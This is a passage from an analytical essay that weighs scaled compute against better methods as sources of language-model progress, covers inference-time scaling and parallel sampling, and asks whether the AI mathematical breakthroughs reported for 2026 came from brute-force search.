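Because gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms. On that basis, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimated 22,000-fold gain, which could reflect better data, small innovations that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate. For a developer who stayed at 10^16 operations, the whole decade of research might have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain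 that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts on chips, would have given over ten years.

The weak point is the extrapolation from small experiments. The transformers tested had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so GPT-3 was about 6,000 times the size of the largest, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI objects in an essay that the conclusion depends on extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude, over which the advantage of transformers might change. The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360, even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10^16 operations. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. However, the widening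 from 7.9 to 29 was measured, and the two scale-dependent changes kept most of the credit in all these sensitivity tests.

### What separated the best models from the rest

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at much larger models, and at exam scores rather than loss. They assembled 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the training compute of each and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, adjusted for guessing. Their regression has the form

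ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

where p is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, the developer term captures what one company does better than others (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder captures whatever is peculiar to a single model.

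The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and log-odds of −1.39. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold during the period, which is 3.7 tenfold steps and adds 3.7 × 0.79, or 2.92. The new log-odds are 1.53, so more compute alone, with no improvement in methods, would raise the model's score on the exam from 20% to about 82%.

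Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. In the regression, compute contributes +2.9 to that rise, shared progress in methods +0.7, and the developer +0.3. The particular model contributes −1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier.

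That conclusion depends partly on uncertain numbers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the analysis uses an outside estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that, and the regression otherwise stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and GPT-4.5 would look much less wasteful. Scaling remained the largest factor without any of the models that depended on this source. The analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, for lack of data on the compute they use while reasoning. With them included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The results therefore describe the years when larger pre-training runs drove the field, and offer little evidence about the reinforcement learning that followed.

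Away from the frontier, methods mattered much more. Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across the full set of models. Some developers matched others' scores with as little as one sixty-first of the compute. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. Among the major developers, the compute used for the smallest model able to score 15% fell 50-fold. Better methods had greatly reduced the compute needed for older abilities, but the newest abilities still came from developers who trained the largest models.

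Some of that efficiency may reflect skill at a particular test. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the 41-fold gap within companies grew to 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had focused their training on mathematics.

### Why the yearly estimates disagree

Researchers often measure progress in methods by the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Published estimates of this factor range from less than 2 to about 60. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it at 6. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability so that they could compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. To measure how much capability extra compute adds, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because within each family the method stays the same and only the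 compute varies. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) added 0.168 points. At a fixed amount of compute, the best models gained 0.297 points a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so matching a year's gain through compute alone would take e^1.77, or about 6, times as much compute.

Central estimates varied across the Llama families from 4 to 20, with a full range of 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that a method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which Gundlach's experiments contradict. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this and say they lacked the data to test it.

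Two further estimates mark the ends of the range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain from better methods at about 1.6 times a year when the data and the model size stay fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests the gain might be 60 times a year, based on the model that needs the least computing power to reach each level of capability.

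| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly cut in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gain at the largest budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
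| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

These studies partly measure different things. The lowest figure excludes better data, which Anson Ho now thinks may account for most of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. The differences between the two networks are far too small to explain that. Better training text could explain part of it, because developers moved from raw web pages to text filtered, rewritten or generated for the tasks they cared about. Ho is not convinced that better data accounts for all of the improvement, and thinks that methods whose gains grow with scale also played an important part.

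Matching an existing model's abilities is also easier than reaching them first, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example described in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute. But that 3%, like most such figures, leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to better methods therefore came from the compute used to train larger models. The highest estimates are probably the most affected, because they are based on the models trained with the least compute.

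### Can anyone divide the credit?

The simplest way to combine methods and compute is to multiply them: C = A × T, where C is now capability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute. With this formula, doubling either one doubles capability, whatever the level of the other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept Gundlach's evidence that the formula is wrong, and offer an extreme alternative to show what could replace it:

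C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Capability is then 10 × 10, or 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the developer has too little compute to use the better methods. Raising T to 100 gives 100 × 100, or 10,000. Ten times the compute therefore produces a hundred times the capability. One tenfold increase comes from the extra compute itself, and the other comes from existing methods that nobody previously had enough compute to use.

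Real methods are less extreme, but the same difficulty arises. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from an LSTM to a transformer multiplies effective compute by about 8 at a small budget and by about 350 at a budget roughly ten million times larger. Suppose a developer goes from a small LSTM to a large transformer. If the developer changes the design first, that change brings an 8-fold gain and scaling up brings the rest. If the developer scales up first, changing the design brings a 350-fold gain. The final model is the same, but design gets 9% of the credit in the first case and 27% in the second, again counting in tenfold steps of effective compute.

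Ho and colleagues credited scaling with 60–95% of the gains using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all the possible orders in which the factors could be added. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but another convention would give a different split, and we could not determine which was right by collecting more data.

Progress in language models required both more compute and better methods, though "scale, not cleverness" is a fair summary of how the best models pulled ahead between 2022 and early 2025. The transformer was a design idea, and most of its value appeared only at compute budgets far beyond those of 2017. If Gundlach's extrapolation is even roughly right, a developer who had stuck with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match the models of 2023. Without the growth in compute, the transformer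 would still have been a useful improvement, worth perhaps a factor of ten. Gundlach's figures suggest that a very small number of ideas produced most of the gains from better methods, and that these ideas differed from the rest in how well they used extra compute. That fits Sutton's preference for general methods, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the scale view, in which ideas hardly matter.

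It is less clear whether progress had to take this form. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large computing budgets because budgets were growing. When the largest training runs used 10^18 operations, researchers had little reason to look for a method that helps only at 10^25, and no way to test one. If compute had stopped growing, they might have put the same effort into getting more from small training runs, as many university groups do now. Because budgets kept rising, the historical record can't show how far ingenuity would have gone without that growth.

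### Finding a method also takes compute

Separating ideas from compute is harder still because researchers use compute to find the ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

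Laboratories need the experiments because small tests can mislead. According to Epoch AI's essay, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but stop working at large scale. Other ideas look poor at small scale but work at large scale, as in Davidson's mixture-of-experts example. Using rewards to train a model to reason would probably have been a waste of effort on GPT-2, but became important with models the size of GPT-4. Hoffmann's team had to train more than 400 models to learn how to divide a compute budget between parameters and text. A group with a hundredth of the compute could have thought of the same rule, but could not have checked that it held for large models.

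## What do faster thinking, longer thinking and many copies add?

Once a model is trained, whoever runs it still decides how much inference compute to spend on a problem. They can use faster chips, so the model takes more steps per second. They can let it write out a longer chain of reasoning, so it takes more steps on each problem. They can also run many copies at once. People call all of these "speed", but they have different effects.

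Faster chips only produce the answer sooner, unless the time saved is used for more steps. Longer reasoning can change which problems a model solves. Running many copies saves time when the work divides into separate parts, and it can find an answer that a single attempt would probably miss.

### Taking more steps

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A model with 36 billion parameters therefore performs about 72 billion operations to produce a one-token answer, whether the question is easy or hard. If it first writes 60,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about 4 × 10^15 operations, and each step can build on results it has already written down. Researchers use the term "inference scaling" for improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, without changing its parameters.

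Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested what longer reasoning adds. They gave models a record of trials with up to 16 on/off variables, and so up to 120 possible pairs, and asked which two variables determined the outcome by a known rule. When a DeepSeek model had to answer immediately, its accuracy soon fell to chance or zero as the number of variables grew. The same model did much better when it wrote out its reasoning, though it was less accurate when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on". DeepSeek R1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, stayed nearly perfect. With very few variables the models mostly checked every pair, but with more they increasingly used each trial to rule pairs out, so some of the extra computation went into a better method than brute force. Another language model classified these strategies, and it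 agreed with human judges 86% of the time.

Inference compute can also make up for a smaller model. A model with 1 billion parameters can generate 70 tokens with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small model given more inference compute could match or beat a larger one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds this trade-off to the Chinchilla formula and concludes that a developer who plans to make many attempts per problem should train a much smaller model, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers tested this on simple tasks, with models of under a billion parameters.

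Longer reasoning brings diminishing returns, much as training does. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model on programming-contest problems and tested it on 456 others, counting a solution only if it passed every test. As reinforcement learning went on, the model wrote more before answering, and its accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling in the number of tokens.

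Training the model to reason at greater length then took too much computation. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation a transformer needs to relate each token to earlier ones. When solutions reached about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 graphics processors. The team could still improve the model by changing the training method. When the team first trained it to judge whether solutions were correct, the model later solved 38% of the problems instead of 33%, with chains of reasoning about as long.

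### Making many attempts

The simplest way to use copies is to have each one try the whole problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. Their model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system fixed 43%. On several tasks, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of attempts increased ten-thousand-fold.

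A short formula gives the benefit for a single problem. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, then p = 0.0001. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. With 30,000 attempts, it is about 95%. But if p = 0, the chance is zero for any number of attempts, so running more copies doesn't help.

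Small tests can't reliably distinguish these two cases. If p is 0.0001, there is a 97% chance that 300 attempts will all fail, as they would if the model could never solve the problem. Roberts and colleagues point out that average scores can cause the opposite error, making impossible problems look solvable. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the problems on a test and no chance of solving the rest, its average score is 10%. Putting 10% into the formula gives a prediction that 100 attempts per problem will solve practically the whole test, but they will solve only half of it.

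Training largely determines p. Zhang and colleagues gave their model 256 attempts per problem at several stages of training. Before the main round of reinforcement learning, it solved at most 59% of the problems, and a version from after that round solved 73%. The training therefore enabled the model to solve some problems it had missed in hundreds of attempts. They note that an earlier study of mathematics found no such increase in the range of problems a model could solve, so the effect may depend on the subject.

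### Recognizing a correct answer

A correct answer among a thousand attempts is of little use if nobody can identify it. Brown's team worked partly on code and formal proofs, where a computer can check each attempt. Without such a checker, much of the gain disappears. In one of Zhang's experiments, at least one of eight attempts was correct for about 54% of the problems. When the model rated each attempt once and submitted the one it rated best, it scored 43%. Rating each attempt eight times raised the score only to 48%.

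Another way to choose an answer is by majority vote, which can lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among 128 attempts will be right less than 1% of the time, because that wrong answer will nearly always get the most votes.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how many attempts are wasted. They tested 84 combinations of four models, seven sets of questions and three ways of choosing an answer. For each combination, they found the number of attempts per question, up to 128, that gave the best overall score, then how many each question needed to reach its own best score. In 78 of the 84 combinations, questions needed on average less than half of the attempts they got. Extra attempts make no difference on questions the model always gets right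 or always gets wrong, and they lower accuracy on questions where it often gives the same wrong answer. Accuracy keeps improving on a minority of questions, which raises the best number for the whole set. The team also trained a small predictor to estimate in advance how many attempts a question needs, which cut running time and memory by more than half with little change in accuracy.

### Starting afresh or correcting a draft

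A model can also revise one attempt repeatedly. Zhang's team had the model check its own solution and rewrite it in response to the criticism, for up to 16 rounds. Accuracy rose from 34% at about 60,000 tokens to 49% at 160,000, compared with 45% for separate attempts using the same number of tokens. With further revision, it leveled off at about 55% after 500,000 tokens. Sixteen separate chains of revision together reached 61% using 7.6 million tokens per problem, so the last 6 points took about 7 million additional tokens, compared with 100,000 for the first 15.

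Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found instead that separate attempts beat successive ones on contest mathematics and programming. When the models could see their earlier answers, they reasoned less and often repeated themselves. One model gave 147 again on its eighth try at a problem whose answer was 735. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy unchanged, so the length of the text did not explain the gap.

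Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Gu's team compared equal numbers of solutions, which favors separate attempts if later revisions contain less reasoning. Zhang's team compared equal numbers of tokens, and its model had also practised criticizing and repairing its own work. When Gu's team showed the models exactly which tests their programs had failed, including tests that are normally hidden, revision matched separate attempts in two of the three models. A further step seems to help most when it brings new information about what went wrong.

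### Steps that have to wait for each other

Copies also save less time than their number suggests, because some steps need the result of earlier ones. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard argument in 1967. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a job takes one copy of a model 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are a chain of dependent steps, so that s = 0.1:

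| Copies | Hours needed | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.01 | 9.99 |

Adding copies can't bring the time below 10 hours. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 saves less than an hour, while keeping 100 copies and doubling the speed of the chips saves more than five. Real projects speed up less than the formula predicts, because the copies also have to divide up the work and combine their results. Faster chips also don't shorten some steps, such as waiting for a cell culture to grow.

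How much of a job must be done in sequence can depend on the method. An LSTM has to process one token at a time even during training, whereas a transformer can process a whole passage at once. That suits graphics processors, which do thousands of operations in parallel, and is one reason developers could make such good use of more hardware once they had the transformer. However, a trained transformer normally still writes one token at a time.

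### Neurons and chips

Signals travel far faster in machines than in bodies. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) gives a top speed of 120 meters per second for human nerves, while electronic signals approach the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast. Operating rates differ even more. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, typically fires a few times per second, while a graphics processor of the kind Zhang's team used runs through more than a billion cycles per second.

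These ratios are a poor measure of how much faster a machine thinks, because the brain has about 10^11 neurons working in parallel and a language model needs billions of operations to produce one token. Comparing finished work is more informative. A model that writes 100 tokens, or about 75 words, a second is about 28 times as fast as a lecturer who speaks 160 words a minute. That is a large advantage, but far less than a factor of a million.

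Copying may be the greater difference between AI and people. Korteling and colleagues observe that what one AI system has learned can be copied directly into others of the same kind, whereas people pass on their skills slowly, through language and example. A company that wants a thousand more copies of its best model needs only the chips to run them.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the figure can be thought of as the number of binary decisions a person makes in a second. Ten bits are enough to pick one option from 1,024 equally likely ones.

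In their calculation for typing, an expert types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. By the same method, the model that writes 75 words a second would produce about 375 bits per second.

The rate is low even when hand speed isn't the limit. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, players study the cube and then solve it without looking. One champion inspected it for 5.5 seconds, and since a cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, he took in about 12 bits per second. Other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, so 10 is a rough order of magnitude. By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister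 can't fully explain this gap, but they connect it with people pursuing one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and let them recover from a stumble. He argued that counting these would give a vastly higher rate, though he accepts the low figure for conscious tasks. Zheng and Meister's reply about unconscious learning is that kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to a narrower range of angles, which amounts to only about two bits of information. But that reply concerns learning from the surroundings, and Sauerbrei's objection was about controlling the body from moment to moment.

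Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the figure is so low because it counts only choices that change the result of a task. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the choice of turn counts, but the grip, the muscle coordination and the corrections by touch do not. Jiang leaves open whether the brain forms plans or meanings faster than behavior shows, since every measurement so far has relied on a person acting through an ordinary body.

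The rate also doesn't measure how good the choices are. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, whether the move is brilliant or a blunder and whether it took a second or an hour. A chess program that examines millions of positions before moving also produces about 5 bits. Ten bits per second therefore measures how fast people make deliberate choices, and each choice could involve an enormous amount of computation.

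## Were the mathematical results of 2026 won by brute force?

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They might have done it by brute force, trying very many possibilities with little guidance about which were promising, much as a chess program examines millions of positions before it moves, most of which no strong player would consider.

Mathematics is a good test case because a computer can check the results. The programming language Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so people only have to confirm that the statement proved is the one they meant. This check doesn't show how the proof was found, though. To judge that, we have to look at how much computation the proof took, how many other attempts failed, and what ideas it contains.

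### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for answers to this question and six others. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations do allow this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

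OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems on September 1, after its staff heard a rumor that two of them had been solved. The model ran as many agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, staff asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

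A person talking at 200 tokens a minute would need about 5,400 working years of 2,000 hours each to say 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That fits the programmer Simon Willison's calculation that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems together would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

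This run was large, but far too small for a blind search. Suppose one attempt at a proof takes 10,000 tokens, so the run's 130 billion tokens allow 13 million attempts. If the proof depends on a series of choices with ten options each, trying every combination takes 10 attempts for one choice, 100 for two and 10 million for seven. Eight choices would take 100 million, more than the run allows. But if the agents could rule out eight of the ten options each time, 13 million attempts would be enough for 23 choices. A long proof involves many more than seven choices, so something must have been guiding the search.

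Some of the guidance came from OpenAI's staff. They had also given the agents some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered this question, for the case with no outside force, in about 50 hours. The result surprised the staff and persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems, so they moved agents from the others to it and gave them the Euler solution to start from. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on to the rest, including the group that later found the proof.

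Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the general strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were simulating fluids on computers to look for a breakdown, then accounting for every possible error. In a 2021 dissertation supervised by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that needed no computer. The pair combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, called layers, into a new solution that does break down. The force in each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not. The AI agents made the combined force smooth, as the prize problem requires. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

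Credit is also disputed. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that they had used several companies' models to solve a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumor was a useful hint that problems of this kind were within reach.

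### Hundreds of results at a much lower price

Most of the mathematical results of 2026 took far less than the thousands of agents and millions of dollars that would suggest brute force. In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One concerned Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can grow before a pattern becomes unavoidable. Among any six people, for example, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. With more than two kinds of relationship, the group can be larger before some three people must all be related in the same way. The model proved that this size grows faster than exponentially as the number of kinds increases.

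On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, per result.

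| Result | Agents | Output tokens | Time for a person to say as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 130 billion | 5,400 working years |
| Euler, no outside force | nearly 100 | perhaps 740 million | 31 working years |
| Average October result | usually one | 1 to 20 million | two weeks to ten months |

The Euler figure assumes that each agent wrote as fast as the average Navier–Stokes agent. The October row is the most useful for judging whether the results came from brute force. Two weeks to ten months is an ordinary time for a mathematician to spend on a hard problem, though people also do much of their thinking without words. A single agent may still try and discard many ideas within a few million tokens, but not millions of ideas.

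Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own count, 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. The solved problems include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as the most important in mathematics. One of the largest results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on the center line of a vertical strip. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Before October, nobody had been able to rule out zeros anywhere in the strip except in a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip's width on each side. As a result, the known formula for the number of primes below x can be wrong by at most about x^(7/8), or 10^14 when x is 10^16. The full hypothesis would reduce that to about x^(1/2), or 10^8. This result did not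 come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computation.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Alpöge then proved the full hypothesis on November 20, working with internal Claude models. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) also refers to proofs of the generalized version, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. Because a professional mathematician worked with the models, the November proof is weaker evidence than the October results of what a model can do from one prompt.

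### Counting the failures

The average cost of a successful result leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or 9%. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result took about 11 attempts and cost $1,100 to $11,000. Counting only complete solutions raises this to about 17 attempts and $1,700 to $17,000. Failed attempts may well have run longer, since nothing stopped them early. If each used ten times as much computation as a success, the cost per result would be about $10,000 to $100,000.

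If each problem used the same number of tokens, all 4,000 together took between 4 and 80 billion, less than Navier–Stokes alone. Counting the failures therefore increases the computation behind the results, but it does not mean they came from a blind search. Trying 4,000 different problems once each is also different from trying one problem 4,000 times. It shows that the model solves a fair share of hard problems, but not that any particular solution was due to luck.

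Some of the information needed for a better estimate is missing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. The company did publish the number of problems attempted, but Leech and colleagues point out that it released prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. If staff ran some problems several times and reported the best run, outsiders could not tell.

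### Are most of the results counterexamples?

In August, Timothy Gowers's *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) made the most careful case that AI depends on large amounts of search. Gowers observed that the most famous problems AI had solved by then had nearly all been settled by counterexamples. A machine can keep guessing until it finds a single example that refutes a general claim, whereas proving the claim requires an argument that covers every case.

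Gowers did not think that this was the real explanation, partly because the line between finding examples and proving theorems is blurred. Mathematicians look for examples while proving general theorems, and many statements can be put in either form. He suggested that language models have two clear advantages, wide knowledge and speed, which suit them to problems where "the best method is to try a lot of ideas". Some ways of looking for an example, such as testing the standard ones in turn or picking one at random, need little more than that. Others depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. For instance, a mathematician may try to prove that no such example exists and learn from exactly where the proof fails.

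He called this judgment a "nose", and thought that the models had less of it than people. ChatGPT often told him that it had reduced an open problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reductions had led to no progress. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts that came before them, so models see few examples of people abandoning a bad idea. A fast machine also benefits less from learning to abandon one. In the example of ten-way choices above, a good nose reduces the ten options to two.

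The evidence about counterexamples changed within months. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, as counterexamples. In December, djbinder compared AI results with those of human mathematicians, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and checking which had been resolved and how. Of the 100 most mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the preceding six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

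These figures remove one reason for thinking that AI solves problems by guessing. They don't refute the explanation Gowers preferred, because an agent can also find a general proof by trying one known method after another. Ranking problems by mentions also favors questions with a name and a precise statement, which are the easiest to give to a machine. But Gowers had argued in August that if the models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce "much more of a flood of results". That flood came eight weeks later, which makes it harder to believe that the models seriously lack a sense of which approaches are promising, though it doesn't prove that they have a good one.

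### New ideas and known tricks

Another approach is to look at the ideas in the proofs. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) argued that AI was very strong at searching and recombining existing ideas but had not yet built a substantial new theory. Its main example was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that a well-known arrangement was about the best possible and tried to prove it. OpenAI's model found a better one by using algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. An expert in that subject would probably have found it by looking for a counterexample, but none had a reason to look.

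This kind of recombination is different from brute force. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. Testing one combination may take days, so success depends on picking a good one early. The Schneier essay itself calls recognizing an unexpected connection a form of creativity. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* quotes a statement from OpenAI that the proof came from a general-purpose model, not a system built to search through proof strategies.

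Human mathematicians recombine ideas too. Among the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected in October, Roman Sauer repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. Sauer's own is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The trick, and two papers that used it, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. If moving a trick to an unexpected place is creative when Sauer does it, it's hard to see why it would be mere search when a model does it, although the model did need Sauer to have invented the trick.

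At least one October proof, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, seems to contain something new. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answers that standard methods give is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which store information so redundantly that a few random checks will reveal an error. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and thought that a proof with a more natural code might still exist.

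In August, Gowers had said he would be convinced by a proof whose method was new and surprising but later came to seem beautiful and natural. His model was the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used an approach he had never thought of trying and set off a burst of further work. The Unique Games proof, as Moshkovitz describes it, is new and surprising, but judging whether it comes to seem beautiful and natural will take time, because mathematicians first have to understand it. Its strangeness could count for or against brute force, since a searcher with less need for economy than a person might also be expected to produce an odd and complicated construction.

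Other judgments are also mixed. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found "some tremendous ideas" in the October papers but called them atrociously written. He 

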